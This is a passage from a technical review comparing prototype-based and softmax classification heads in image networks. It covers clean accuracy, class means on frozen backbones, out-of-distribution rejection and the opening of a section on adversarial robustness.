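Both heads need the same backbone, trained on the same images with the same schedule and augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). Papers that use a backbone of the same name can still differ in these respects. On CIFAR-100, Pang and colleagues report 72.9% for a ResNet-32 with a softmax head, while Mettes and colleagues report 64.4%. This 8.5-point difference is far larger than the usual gap between heads, so the experimenter has to retrain the softmax baseline instead of copying a figure from another paper.

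A fair comparison gives each head the same number of trial settings and chooses among them on validation images, which are held back from both training and the final test. Using identical settings for both heads can be unfair. The gradients of cross-entropy and of a squared distance differ greatly in size, so a learning rate (the step size of training) that suits one loss may make the other train badly. Mettes and colleagues saw this in a side experiment that predicted the year of a painting. With a learning rate of 0.01, their method's average error was 84.4 and an ordinary squared-error baseline's was 210.7. With 0.001, the errors were 76.3 and 110.3. The lead shrank from 126 to 34 because the baseline needed the smaller rate.

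The random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training images, also affects accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so 0.1 points is ten images. If two networks are equally good but exactly one of them is right on 500 of the images, chance alone typically makes their scores differ by about √500, or 22 images (0.22 points). Training each head with several seeds and reporting the spread shows whether a gap is larger than this chance variation.

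Finally, both heads need the same rule for choosing the checkpoint, either the last epoch or the one with the best validation accuracy.

### Early results on small images

Yang and colleagues compared softmax and prototype heads on CIFAR-10 with four networks. Model C is an older all-convolutional design. Batch normalization rescales the signals between layers. The table gives the softmax head's accuracy in percent and each prototype version's gain over it in percentage points.

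| Network | Softmax accuracy | Gain, distance softmax | Gain, distance softmax + prototype loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90.26 | +0.44 | +0.54 |
| Model C with batch normalization | 91.37 | +0.22 | +0.53 |
| ResNet-20 | 91.32 | +0.14 | +0.31 |
| ResNet-32 | 92.50 | +0.10 | +0.13 |

The prototype head is more accurate in every row, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent gain, but unequal tuning would produce the same pattern, since the prototype heads have settings (γ and λ) that the softmax head lacks. The softmax figure for Model C comes from another paper. Among the three networks whose baselines were trained in the same study as the prototype heads, the gain is smallest for the ResNet-32, which has the strongest baseline.

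On the 3,755 Chinese characters, the distance softmax reached 97.58% and the softmax baseline 97.55%. The difference is about 67 of 224,590 test images, roughly one standard error of either figure. This baseline figure is also copied from earlier work, and Yang and colleagues had added batch normalization to the earlier network and changed its activation function to improve training. Even so, two of their four prototype losses did worse than the baseline. Their stated aim was to match the softmax head, and these results support no stronger claim than that.

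The MMC loss, which pulls features to fixed centres without a softmax, was slightly less accurate than softmax cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues trained the same ResNet-32 with each loss for 200 epochs. MMC had an accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10, against 92.9% for softmax cross-entropy, and 71.9% on CIFAR-100, against 72.9%. They don't report the variation between seeds. The CIFAR-10 difference is probably noise, but the CIFAR-100 difference, which amounts to 100 test images, may be a small real loss of accuracy. Their MMC network reached a low test error sooner, with little extra computation.

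Mettes and colleagues ran the best-controlled of these early tests, with three seeds per method. Their fixed prototypes reached 65.0 ± 0.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 64.4 ± 0.4% for softmax cross-entropy, and they call the scores similar. They also tried a softmax over cosines to learned prototypes, which reached only 55.5%, possibly because it lacked the scaling factor γ that cosine scores need.

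Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati report the largest gain on balanced data, almost four points on CIFAR-100. This gain required several additional loss terms, so it is stronger evidence about the loss than about the decision rule.

### The gap that checkpoint selection produced

On CIFAR-10, Fostiropoulos and Itti list 88.98% clean accuracy for their prototype model and 82.76% for a ResNet-18 with a softmax head. The ResNet's figure comes from the checkpoint that best resisted attack. The same network otherwise reaches 92.2%, about three points above the prototype model.

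Selecting the most robust checkpoint lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy by 9.4 points, with almost no gain in robustness. At that checkpoint, its accuracy was 10.8% under the one-step attack and 0.1% under the seven-step attack. When a network has almost no robustness, the choice of its most robust checkpoint is nearly arbitrary, and the chosen checkpoint is probably an early one.

Comparing 88.98% with 92.2% would also be unfair, because the two figures come from different selection rules. Fostiropoulos and Itti say that all their models can reach the usual clean accuracy with lower robustness, but they give no such figure for their own method. Their lead on SVHN, 94.9% against 92.1%, has the same problem, and they don't report the softmax network's accuracy on that dataset without the selection.

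Researchers who care about both clean accuracy and robustness can still choose checkpoints by robustness on validation images. But they should then report clean and robust accuracy from the same checkpoint, alongside the clean accuracy of a softmax network selected for clean accuracy. Otherwise readers can't see how much selecting for robustness lowered clean accuracy.

### ImageNet

Wang and colleagues trained ResNets and Swin, a transformer, from scratch on ImageNet with their class-average head. It beat the softmax head by 0.24 to 0.32 percentage points of accuracy. A ResNet-50 reached 76.49%, against 76.20% with softmax, a difference of about 145 of the 50,000 validation images. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 0.23 to 0.24 points.

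The extra prototypes per class seem to account for the ImageNet lead over softmax. Using four sub-centroids per class instead of one raised the ResNet-101's accuracy by half a point, more than the lead itself, so with a single centroid the head would have been slightly behind softmax.

In newer work, Koromilas and colleagues report a larger gain on ImageNet, with 76.7% for their NTCE loss and 75.4% for cross-entropy. NormFace reached 76.4%, so most of the gain comes from giving features and prototypes unit length. These runs used batches of 4,096 images, which suit NTCE, but cross-entropy often needs its learning rate retuned at that size. A cross-entropy baseline tuned at a smaller batch size would be harder to beat.

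Replacing a well-tuned softmax head with a prototype-matching head on a large balanced dataset should change clean accuracy by no more than about one percentage point, up or down.

### Class means on a frozen backbone

Many classifiers now use a large pretrained backbone with frozen weights. The prototype head that takes the least compute for such a backbone is the set of class means. The natural baseline is a linear layer trained on the same features, called a linear readout.

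In the comparison by Avidan and colleagues, the readout was a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes the margin between classes. They used 90% of the ImageNet data to compute the means and train the readout, and 10% to test both. The readout led by an average of 4.7 points over 15 backbones, but the lead differed clearly by training method. It was at most 1.6 points on the three backbones trained with class labels. On the twelve trained without them, it averaged 5.8 points and was never below 2.8.

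Neural collapse would predict this, since training with a softmax head aligns the class means with the classifier weights. But the test probably overstates the accuracy of the class means on the supervised backbones. Avidan and colleagues took their test images from the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, and the ResNet-50 and the ConvNeXt-B were presumably trained on those images with their labels. Features of training images are closer to their class means than features of new images are, so the class means could fall further behind on new images.

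Size matters as well. The table shows the DINOv3 transformers, which share one method of training without labels.

| Parameters in the backbone | Class-mean accuracy (%) | Lead of the trained readout (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 70.6 | 10.0 |
| 29 million | 73.8 | 8.4 |
| 86 million | 79.4 | 5.8 |
| 300 million | 84.5 | 2.8 |
| 840 million | 85.5 | 2.8 |
| 7 billion | 85.5 | 3.0 |

The linear layer's lead over class means shrinks as backbones grow to 300 million parameters, then stays at about three points. That is still a large gap, given how little compute it takes to train a linear layer on stored features. Class means are therefore a good first check of a backbone but usually a poor final head, unless the classes change often.

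Results on tabular data are similar. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares a model's learned head with class means computed from its last layer. Over 49 datasets and five seeds, the learned head has an accuracy of 86.4%, and the class means have 85.4% with either Euclidean or cosine scoring. The two sets of predictions still differ on about 7 to 8% of cases, so replacing the head of a classifier already in use can change individual predictions even when overall accuracy is nearly the same.

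*Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) shows that the weight vectors of a trained softmax head also work well as prototypes for a cosine classifier. The justification is again neural collapse, but real networks only approach it, so the cosine classifier and the original head will disagree on some images.

### A case where distance matching failed

Matching by distance can also perform very badly. *ProtoSemImage* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) classifies documents by first turning each one into an image, in which every sentence is a row and every word is a pixel with four learned channels. A convolutional network then processes the image. The paper compares three ways of turning the network's output into a class: a pooled linear layer with softmax, vector prototypes, and prototypes that are themselves images, matched to the document row by row. The table gives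 accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Product reviews, 10 classes | Newsgroup posts, 20 classes | Film reviews, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 62.1 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| Vector prototypes | 39.1 | 17.0 | 68.9 |
| Image prototypes | 41.5 | 17.8 | 69.8 |

On the product reviews, the softmax version did as well as a standard text network that took the full words as input (61.8%). Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki conclude that the 20.6-point loss there comes from the distance matching, not the four-channel compression.

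The diagnosis is correct but incomplete, because "matching" covers both the decision rule and its training. A distance softmax with one vector per class is a linear layer, so its form can hardly explain why the vector prototypes score 23 points below another linear layer. The features may contribute, since the prototype models scale them to length one and the pooled softmax readout summarizes the rows differently. Training is the more likely cause. Each run used 10,000 documents and six epochs, and at a lower learning rate the distance classifier was still near chance when training ended. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki also call the matching undertrained rather than fundamentally inadequate.

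The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. Over three seeds, the image prototypes averaged 35.4% on the product reviews, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so the 41.5% in the table comes from a fairly lucky run. Still, the softmax head learned quickly with an amount of training that left the prototype heads far behind, so a project limited to short training runs should test both.

### Small training sets

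The most striking accuracy claim for prototype heads is about small training sets. Yang and colleagues trained a prototype head and a softmax head on random subsets of MNIST's 60,000 training images, repeating each run five times. The table shows the mean accuracy in percent and the spread.

| Training images | Softmax | Distance softmax + prototype loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (100%) | 99.08 ± 0.10 | 99.33 ± 0.10 |
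| 30,000 (50%) | 98.07 ± 0.39 | 99.12 ± 0.10 |
| 18,000 (30%) | 92.68 ± 4.52 | 98.89 ± 0.10 |
| 6,000 (10%) | 86.12 ± 6.00 | 97.80 ± 0.22 |
| 3,000 (5%) | 73.95 ± 6.10 | 96.44 ± 0.40 |
| 1,800 (3%) | 50.79 ± 17.44 | 94.90 ± 0.58 |

With 3% of the data, the prototype model leads by 44 points. Its accuracy is respectable, but the softmax accuracy is far too low for the task. Giving each test digit the label of the training image with the closest raw pixels should get around 90% right with 1,800 examples. The 17-point spread between runs also suggests that some of the softmax networks had barely learned anything.

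The unusual backbone is a likely cause. It produced only two features per image, so that Yang and colleagues could plot them, and the softmax head had to separate ten digits in that plane. A linear layer with biases can represent any distance softmax with one prototype per class, even in two dimensions, so a good solution existed for the softmax head but training didn't find it. The experiment shows that the prototype loss makes training much more reliable when features are few and data scarce, but it can't show how large the advantage would be with 512 features.

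With a full ResNet-18 trained on 10% of the SVHN training images, Fostiropoulos and Itti's model reached 87% accuracy, compared with 60% for the softmax network. But softmax networks with an added contrastive loss did about as well as their model, and the older distance softmax did clearly worse than it. The benefit therefore seems to come from how the loss groups the features, and a designer can get it without changing the head.

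Mettes and colleagues measured smaller gains that are easier to believe. They gave the CIFAR-100 classes between 2 and 200 training images each, and their fixed prototypes scored 46.4% against 44.2% for softmax. On a set of 200 bird species with about 30 training images each, the prototypes scored 47.3% and softmax scored 43.1%. All the networks started from random weights, but someone with 30 images per class would normally start from a pretrained backbone, which might remove much of the advantage.

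### Adding a class without retraining

A softmax head normally needs further training to learn a new class, and that training usually has to include images of the old classes so the network doesn't forget them. With a prototype head, one can run the new class's images through the backbone, average their features and store the average as a new prototype.

Yang and colleagues tested this by training on the ten MNIST digits and then adding one class of CIFAR-10 photographs, such as aeroplanes, without retraining. They did this separately for eight of the ten photograph classes. Accuracy was 99.27% on the digits alone and between 99.20% and 99.24% on all eleven classes. If the test included all 1,000 test photographs of the new class, the classifier made 11 to 15 more errors on the 11,000 images than on the digits alone.

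The test is easy because a photograph of an aeroplane looks nothing like a handwritten digit, and each trial adds only one class. Telling a new breed of dog from the breeds already in the system is much harder, since the backbone was never trained to separate them. Compressing the old classes strongly could make this even harder, because features that have collapsed onto a few directions carry little information about new distinctions. A more demanding test would hold back some classes of a single dataset, add them using their class means, and report accuracy on the old and new classes separately.

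In principle, an ordinary softmax classifier can also add a class this way. If its weight vectors are used as cosine prototypes, the unit-length mean of the new class's features can be added as another prototype, although it may need a small correction to make its scores comparable to those of the trained ones.

### Parameters and speed

The choice of head makes little difference to the size or speed of the whole classifier. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. Its softmax head has 2,049,000 weights, and a head with one prototype per class has 2,048,000. The four sub-centroids per class that Wang and colleagues use contain 8,192,000 numbers. These aren't learned as weights, so the method has about two million fewer learned parameters than the softmax network, but the finished classifier still has to store them.

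At test time, the squared distance to each prototype needs only one new dot product, $m_k \cdot h$, because the program can store each $\lVert m_k \rVert^2$ in advance and compute $\lVert h \rVert^2$ once per image. With one prototype per class, the head does about two million multiplications, like the softmax head, and with four it does about eight million. The backbone does roughly four billion, so the four-prototype head adds about 0.2%.

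A k-nearest-neighbour classifier on the same features would have to store a feature vector for each of the 1.28 million training images. That is about 2.6 billion numbers, some 320 times as many as four sub-centroids per class require.

Training time differs a little more. Keeping the class averages up to date slows ImageNet training by about 5%. Fixed prototypes need less computation, because Mettes and colleagues' loss compares each image only with its own class's prototype. After supervised contrastive training, using the class means as prototypes removes the separate stage of fitting a linear classifier, which Koromilas and colleagues say takes hours. Elaborate matching can be slow, however. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki's row-by-row alignment took up most of their running time, which is why they trained on only 10,000 documents.

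## Rejecting inputs from outside the training classes

The nearest-prototype rule assigns every image to a class, even an image from outside the training classes. Yang and colleagues' digit classifier would have labelled every aeroplane as a digit before they added a prototype for aeroplanes. To reject such an image, a classifier needs a score for how well the image fits any of its classes, and a threshold on that score.

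### Setting a threshold and measuring rejection

The most common score for rejecting inputs is the highest class probability, because every classifier already produces one. A prototype head also provides the raw distance to the nearest prototype. To set the threshold, the designer runs held-out images of the known classes through the network and sorts their scores. With 1,000 such images, a threshold at the 950th smallest distance accepts 95% of them.

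The designer then runs out-of-distribution (OOD) images through the same network. FPR95 is the share of these images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores as more likely to be OOD than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%.

Suppose four ordinary images lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from their nearest prototypes, and three OOD images lie at 4, 5 and 8. The OOD image is farther away in 10 of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is 83%. A threshold that accepts all four ordinary images also accepts two of the three OOD images. A threshold of 3 rejects every OOD image, but also rejects the ordinary image at distance 6.

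Neither measure gives the share of rejections that are mistakes in practice. If 100 of 10,000 images come from outside the training classes and FPR95 is 10%, the classifier rejects 90 of those 100 images and 495 ordinary ones, so about 85% of its rejections are mistakes.

The results also depend heavily on which OOD images the designer picks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a shared benchmark, divides them into near sets, which resemble the training classes, and far sets, which don't. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, and the far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, and they tune detectors on 20 further Tiny ImageNet classes that appear in no test set. Several earlier papers had tuned on the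 test images.

(They count OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary images rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. Most papers on prototype heads use the definition above. AUROC is the same either way, which makes it the safer number to compare across papers.)

### The score matters more than the head's name

In the three-class example, a threshold of 3 on the raw distance rejects the images at (10, 0) and (1, 0, 5), while a threshold of 0.95 on the distance-softmax probability accepts both. The softmax cancels the part of the distance that all classes share, so rejecting by the highest probability discards the one signal a prototype head has that a softmax head lacks.

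Yang and colleagues tested both scores on a network trained on MNIST digits, using the CIFAR-10 test photographs as foreign images. The table compares the three methods at thresholds that accept about 99% of the digits. The last column assumes they used all 10,000 test photographs.

| Score | Digits accepted (%) | Photographs rejected (%) | Photographs let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax head, highest probability | 99.14 | 25.17 | 7,483 |
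| Distance softmax, highest probability | 99.21 | 96.31 | 369 |
| Raw distance | 99.20 | 99.99 | 1 |

The last two rows come from the same trained network, so the score alone accounts for the drop from 369 to 1. The first two rows use the same kind of score, and the two heads can represent the same classifiers, so the much larger gap between them must come from training. The prototype loss packed each digit into a tight cluster. This backbone again produced only two features, so the softmax network spread its ten digits across a plane, and a photograph that lands far out in such a plane gets a confident label. The softmax network had to reject a quarter of the digits in order to reject 98% of the photographs.

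Yang and colleagues' test, in which an MNIST classifier has to reject CIFAR-10 images, is about as easy as rejection tests get, because the photographs look almost nothing like white digits on a black background. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 100% for the reverse pair, in which a CIFAR-10 classifier has to reject MNIST digits. Its classifier uses CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. Yang and colleagues' test therefore demonstrates the advantage of raw distance in principle, but not how large that advantage will be when the outside images look like the training images.

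Fostiropoulos and Itti ran a harder test with a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN house numbers. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent. Their "ImageNet" is the small-image version, and LSUN is a set of scene photographs.

| OOD images | Softmax head | Older prototype loss (DCE) | Their prototype head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.8 / 73.8 | 89.2 / 86.4 | 9.9 / 96.3 |
| LSUN | 68.5 / 86.4 | 94.0 / 80.6 | 9.2 / 96.8 |
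| Gaussian noise | 92.5 / 57.8 | 23.0 / 96.3 | 4.8 / 95.5 |

Fostiropoulos and Itti scored every network, including their own, by its highest class probability, without using the raw distance. They leave a rejection method designed for their head to future work. The strong results in the table therefore measure how training arranged the features.

The comparison also doesn't show that the proposed loss improves rejection. With one prototype per class, that loss and the DCE baseline differ only in settings such as γ, yet their FPR95 on ImageNet images differs by 79 points. A softmax network with an added triplet loss, which pulls images of a class together, also did much better than DCE, with an FPR95 of 42.5%. If the baseline checkpoints were chosen for resistance to attack, some may also have been far from their best at rejection.

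On noise, the older loss has the better AUROC but the worse FPR95. This can happen if most of the noise images score just below the newer model's threshold for accepting 95% of house numbers, while the 5% of house numbers it rejects score lower still. All three OOD sources are also very different from house numbers, and Zhang and colleagues dropped resized copies of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet from their benchmark because visible artefacts made rejection trivial. If Fostiropoulos and Itti used those copies, which were common at the time, their figures would be too optimistic.

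### When a foreign image lands on a prototype

A raw distance can help only if the backbone places images from outside the training classes far from the prototypes. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues explain that prototype networks reject well because a radial-basis head gives nearly uniform probabilities far from its prototypes, which assumes that the backbone has already placed the images there. They report no rejection experiment in their main text and rely on published results for other prototype networks. One of the best of these networks, PIPNet, doesn't use a radial-basis similarity, so they concede that the ability to reject extends beyond the case their argument covers.

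A backbone trained to separate the known classes can ignore anything in the image that doesn't help, so it can give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). In their toy problem, two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, normally lie between about −3 and 3, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. A network that ignores $x_2$ classifies perfectly, but it gives (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), although nothing like (1, 1000) occurred in training.

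If an image from outside the training classes produces the same h as one from inside them, no head can tell the two apart, because softmax probabilities, distances to prototypes, distances to stored training features and all other functions of h will be the same for both. A detector could use earlier layers instead, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a detector that combined several layers did worse than its last-layer version on all eight averages, one for near images and one for far images with each of four training sets.

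Van Amersfoort and colleagues designed their method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), around this problem. The head gives each class a centroid $e_c$ and a weight matrix $W_c$ of its own, and turns distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h - e_c \rVert^2}{2 n \sigma^2}\right),$$

where n is the length of the centroid and σ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity falls. With σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.1 per coordinate gives a similarity of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and running averages update the centroids. The largest $K_c$ gives both the class and the rejection score, so the score never goes through a softmax across classes.

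To prevent collapse, they add a penalty on the gradient of the summed similarities with respect to the image x:

$$\lambda \left( \Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Big\rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2 .$$

The penalty discourages gradients larger than one, which make the network's output erratic, and gradients smaller than one, which make it insensitive to changes in the image. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, a version that penalized only large gradients still assigned high certainty to points far from the data.

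With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the foreign set, the penalty decided whether the radial-basis head was any use for rejection:

| Model | AUROC (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one network | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 94.1 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 86.1 ± 3.2 | 94.2 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 92.7 ± 1.3 | 93.2 |
| Five softmax networks, averaged | 93.3 ± 0.8 | 95.2 |

Without the penalty, the distance-based score did worse than the plain softmax network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 classes vary so much internally that pulling each class's images toward its centroid encourages the network to discard differences between images. The penalty lowered accuracy by one point and raised the training time per epoch from 27 to 103 seconds, about as long as training five softmax networks. At test time, DUQ was about four times as fast as the five networks.

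Collapse doesn't affect every pair of datasets equally. When networks were trained on FashionMNIST (photographs of clothing) and tested on rejecting MNIST digits, DUQ's AUROC was 94.8% without the gradient penalty and at best 95.5% with it, against 84.3% for softmax. *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method* (Sit, Keith and Bergen, 2024) reports 95.1% on the same pair for a method that uses the distance to the nearest class average and no gradient penalty. A result on this pair alone therefore provides little evidence that a method prevents collapse.

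DUQ has been hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that attempts to train it with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet failed to reach reasonable quality. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty. Training became possible when the penalty was replaced with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Against SVHN images, this version of DUQ scored 88.7 with a spread of 6.3, compared with 89.6 and a spread of 1.6 for DDU, another method. The class matrices are also an obstacle to scaling. With 512 features, centroids of length 512 and 1,000 classes, they hold 262 million weights, about 500 times as many as a softmax head.

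DDU keeps the softmax head to choose the class and uses prototypes only to reject images. As described in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, the designer trains the network with spectral normalization, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features, and rejects images whose features have low density under every class's distribution. The class averages act as the prototypes.

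A more thorough remedy is a backbone that can't collapse. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) drops DUQ's penalty and builds the network so that it is bi-Lipschitz, which means that for any two images x and x′ and fixed positive numbers a and b,

$$a \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h - h' \rVert \le b \lVert x - x' \rVert .$$

The left-hand inequality keeps different images apart in feature space, but no continuous function can do this for all points of a space while mapping them into a space with fewer dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers and a standard ResNet-18 feature vector has 512, so the guarantee can't hold for every possible image unless the feature vector is at least as long as the image. The inequality also preserves pixel distances between images, which are a poor guide to what the images show. An image from outside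 the training classes can be kept apart from every training image and still end up close to a prototype.

Sensitive detectors can also wrongly reject valid images, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images of the known classes to the set that a detector should accept, and all the detectors they tried had serious trouble with the expanded set. A designer who rejects by distance should include such images when measuring false alarms.

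### Training features for rejection

Other designs change the loss to leave more space between the classes for foreign images. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) introduced IsoMax, which replaces the squared distance in the distance softmax with the plain distance, so the common term no longer cancels. In the running example with γ = 1, the probability of class A falls from 0.72 at (1, 0) to 0.47 at (1, 0, 5), while with the squared distance it stays at 0.995. But the IsoMax probability is 0.92 at (10, 0), higher than at (1, 0), so it still can't be used to reject images that lie too far out along a class's own direction.

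IsoMax also multiplies the distances by a constant during training and removes the constant at test time, which leaves the test probabilities more spread out. *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (2021) scales features and prototypes to length one and rejects an input if its distance to the nearest prototype is too large. Scaling limits the distances to at most 2 and makes them comparable across classes, but, as with cosine scoring, the score no longer reflects unusual feature lengths.

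CIDER, the method that Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, also uses unit-length features. Each prototype is a running average of its class. One loss term is a softmax over cosines, which pulls images to their prototypes, and a second pushes the prototypes apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i} \log \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} e^{\,m_i \cdot m_j / \tau} .$$

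CIDER's second loss term moves the class prototypes apart, on the reasoning that images from outside the training classes tend to land between them. A fox, for instance, falls between cats and dogs, so moving cats and dogs apart leaves the fox farther from both. On CIFAR-10, the prototypes were 67° apart on average under cross-entropy and 88° apart under CIDER, fairly close to the 96.4° of a simplex arrangement. CIFAR-100 images were only about 7° farther from their nearest prototype than ordinary test images were under cross-entropy, but 31° farther under CIDER.

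With CIFAR-100 as the training set, CIDER had an average FPR95 of 46.9% over five far sets. Rejecting inputs by a softmax network's highest probability gave 83.1%, and a supervised contrastive network with the same rejection score as CIDER had 60.2%. Adding the dispersion term raised AUROC on LSUN from 85.8% to 96.3%, but lowered it on Places365, a set of scenes, from 79.6% to 73.4%, slightly worse than the plain softmax network. Clean accuracy was 75.2% without the term and 75.4% with it.

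CIDER decides whether to reject a new image by its distance to its 300th nearest neighbour among the stored training features, rather than its distance to the prototypes. The prototypes shape the features during training and aren't needed afterwards.

*Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives each class several prototypes on the sphere, on the grounds that one point is too crude a model of a varied class. It reports better rejection than earlier methods, but the designer has to choose the number of prototypes by hand. Extra prototypes did little for clean accuracy, but rejection requires the head to describe where a class's features lie as well as separate them from those of other classes.

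### How ordinary softmax networks compare

All these designs compete with post-hoc detectors, which compute a rejection score from a softmax network after training. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods, and the table gives near and far AUROC in percent for a few of them. CIDER represents training with prototypes, while the other methods in the table use networks trained with cross-entropy. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance to the class means, adjusted for how the features spread. The ASH detector trims the backbone's activations at test time.

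| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest training features | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| CIDER | 90.7 / 94.7 | 80.6 / 90.7 | 69.0 / 92.2 |

The rows for nearest training features and CIDER use the same kind of score, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of CIDER's training. That training improves results by less than two points on CIFAR-10, worsens them on ImageNet-200 and has mixed effects on full ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the dataset used for its headline result, CIDER does better than the highest softmax probability on far images (80.5% against 77.8%) but seven points worse on near ones (73.1% against 80.3%). Ming and colleagues' main CIFAR-100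 tests did not include near images.

The Mahalanobis detector, which adds class means to an existing softmax network and rejects inputs by distance, works tolerably with ten classes but fails with 200 or 1,000. No detector in the table ranks first on every dataset. ASH, for example, ranks last on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet.

The most direct recent test of an actual prototype head found no advantage. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* trained a ResNet-18 five times with each loss under the OpenOOD rules. For the prototype head, it used Yang and colleagues' combination of distance softmax and prototype loss. The table gives AUROC for near and far out-of-distribution inputs.

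| Training set | Cross-entropy | Prototype loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2 / 91.0 | 87.9 / 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.9 / 80.5 | 80.0 / 79.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.5 / 91.2 | 80.8 / 89.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the difference between the prototype and softmax heads is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet-200, the prototype head is 2.7 points behind on images from classes similar to the training classes, and the spread between runs is only about 0.2 points.

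However, the comparison scored the prototype networks by highest probability or by the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, rather than by raw distance. It also chose λ, the weight of the pull towards the prototype, by clean accuracy, which gave 0.01 or 0.001. With such a weak pull, the raw distance is unlikely to become meaningful. The study is therefore good evidence that a prototype head scored like a softmax head is no better at rejecting outside inputs, but it leaves open how the same networks would do with a stronger pull and a distance threshold.

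Most work from 2026 has moved away from this question. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares its detector with 22 others, all of which OpenOOD categorizes as post-hoc. Another line of work starts from CLIP, which classifies an image by the cosine similarity between its features and the text features of each class name. The text features act as prototypes that need no task-specific training. Newer detectors add text features for things outside the known classes, so that an image from outside those classes has something better to match.

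With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes, *TINS* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 0.2% on iNaturalist, a far set of plant and animal photographs, and 61.7% on SSB-hard, a near set. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it reports a near-set FPR95 of 33.4%, compared with 62.5% for an earlier CLIP-based detector. Detectors pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions can reject nearly all images in some far sets, but they still often accept images from classes similar to the known ones.

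For a trained softmax network, the highest probability and the nearest-neighbour distance are worth trying as rejection scores before replacing the head. If the network uses a prototype head for other reasons, its raw distances are available without extra computation, and a test on classes similar to the training classes will show whether the distances improve rejection over the probability alone.

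## Measuring robustness to adversarial images

Unlike the images in a rejection test, adversarial images are made to fool the classifier. The attacker starts from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and searches for a slightly altered copy that it gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after this search. It is an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because a better search may find altered copies that a worse one missed. A high figure can therefore mean a robust classifier or a poor attack. The two best-known claims that training with prototypes improves robustness, both from 2019, relied on poor attacks.

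### How an attack works

The usual attack budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. An image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours), each with 256 possible brightness levels, and the attacker may shift every number by up to 8 levels, which people hardly notice. The attacker also has a full copy of the network, including its weights, which is known as the white-box setting.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes a gradient as training does, but changes the image x instead of the weights:

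$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(x + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\big).$$

Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and clipping brings any value outside the budget back to its limit. A single step as large as the budget is the one-step attack of earlier sections. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network, so its result is a distance rather than an accuracy.

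PGD can fail because it takes too few steps, or steps of the wrong size. It can also fail because raising its loss does not move the image towards a wrong classification. A new head with a new training loss makes the second failure more likely, since the attack's usual loss was designed for a softmax head.

### AutoAttack

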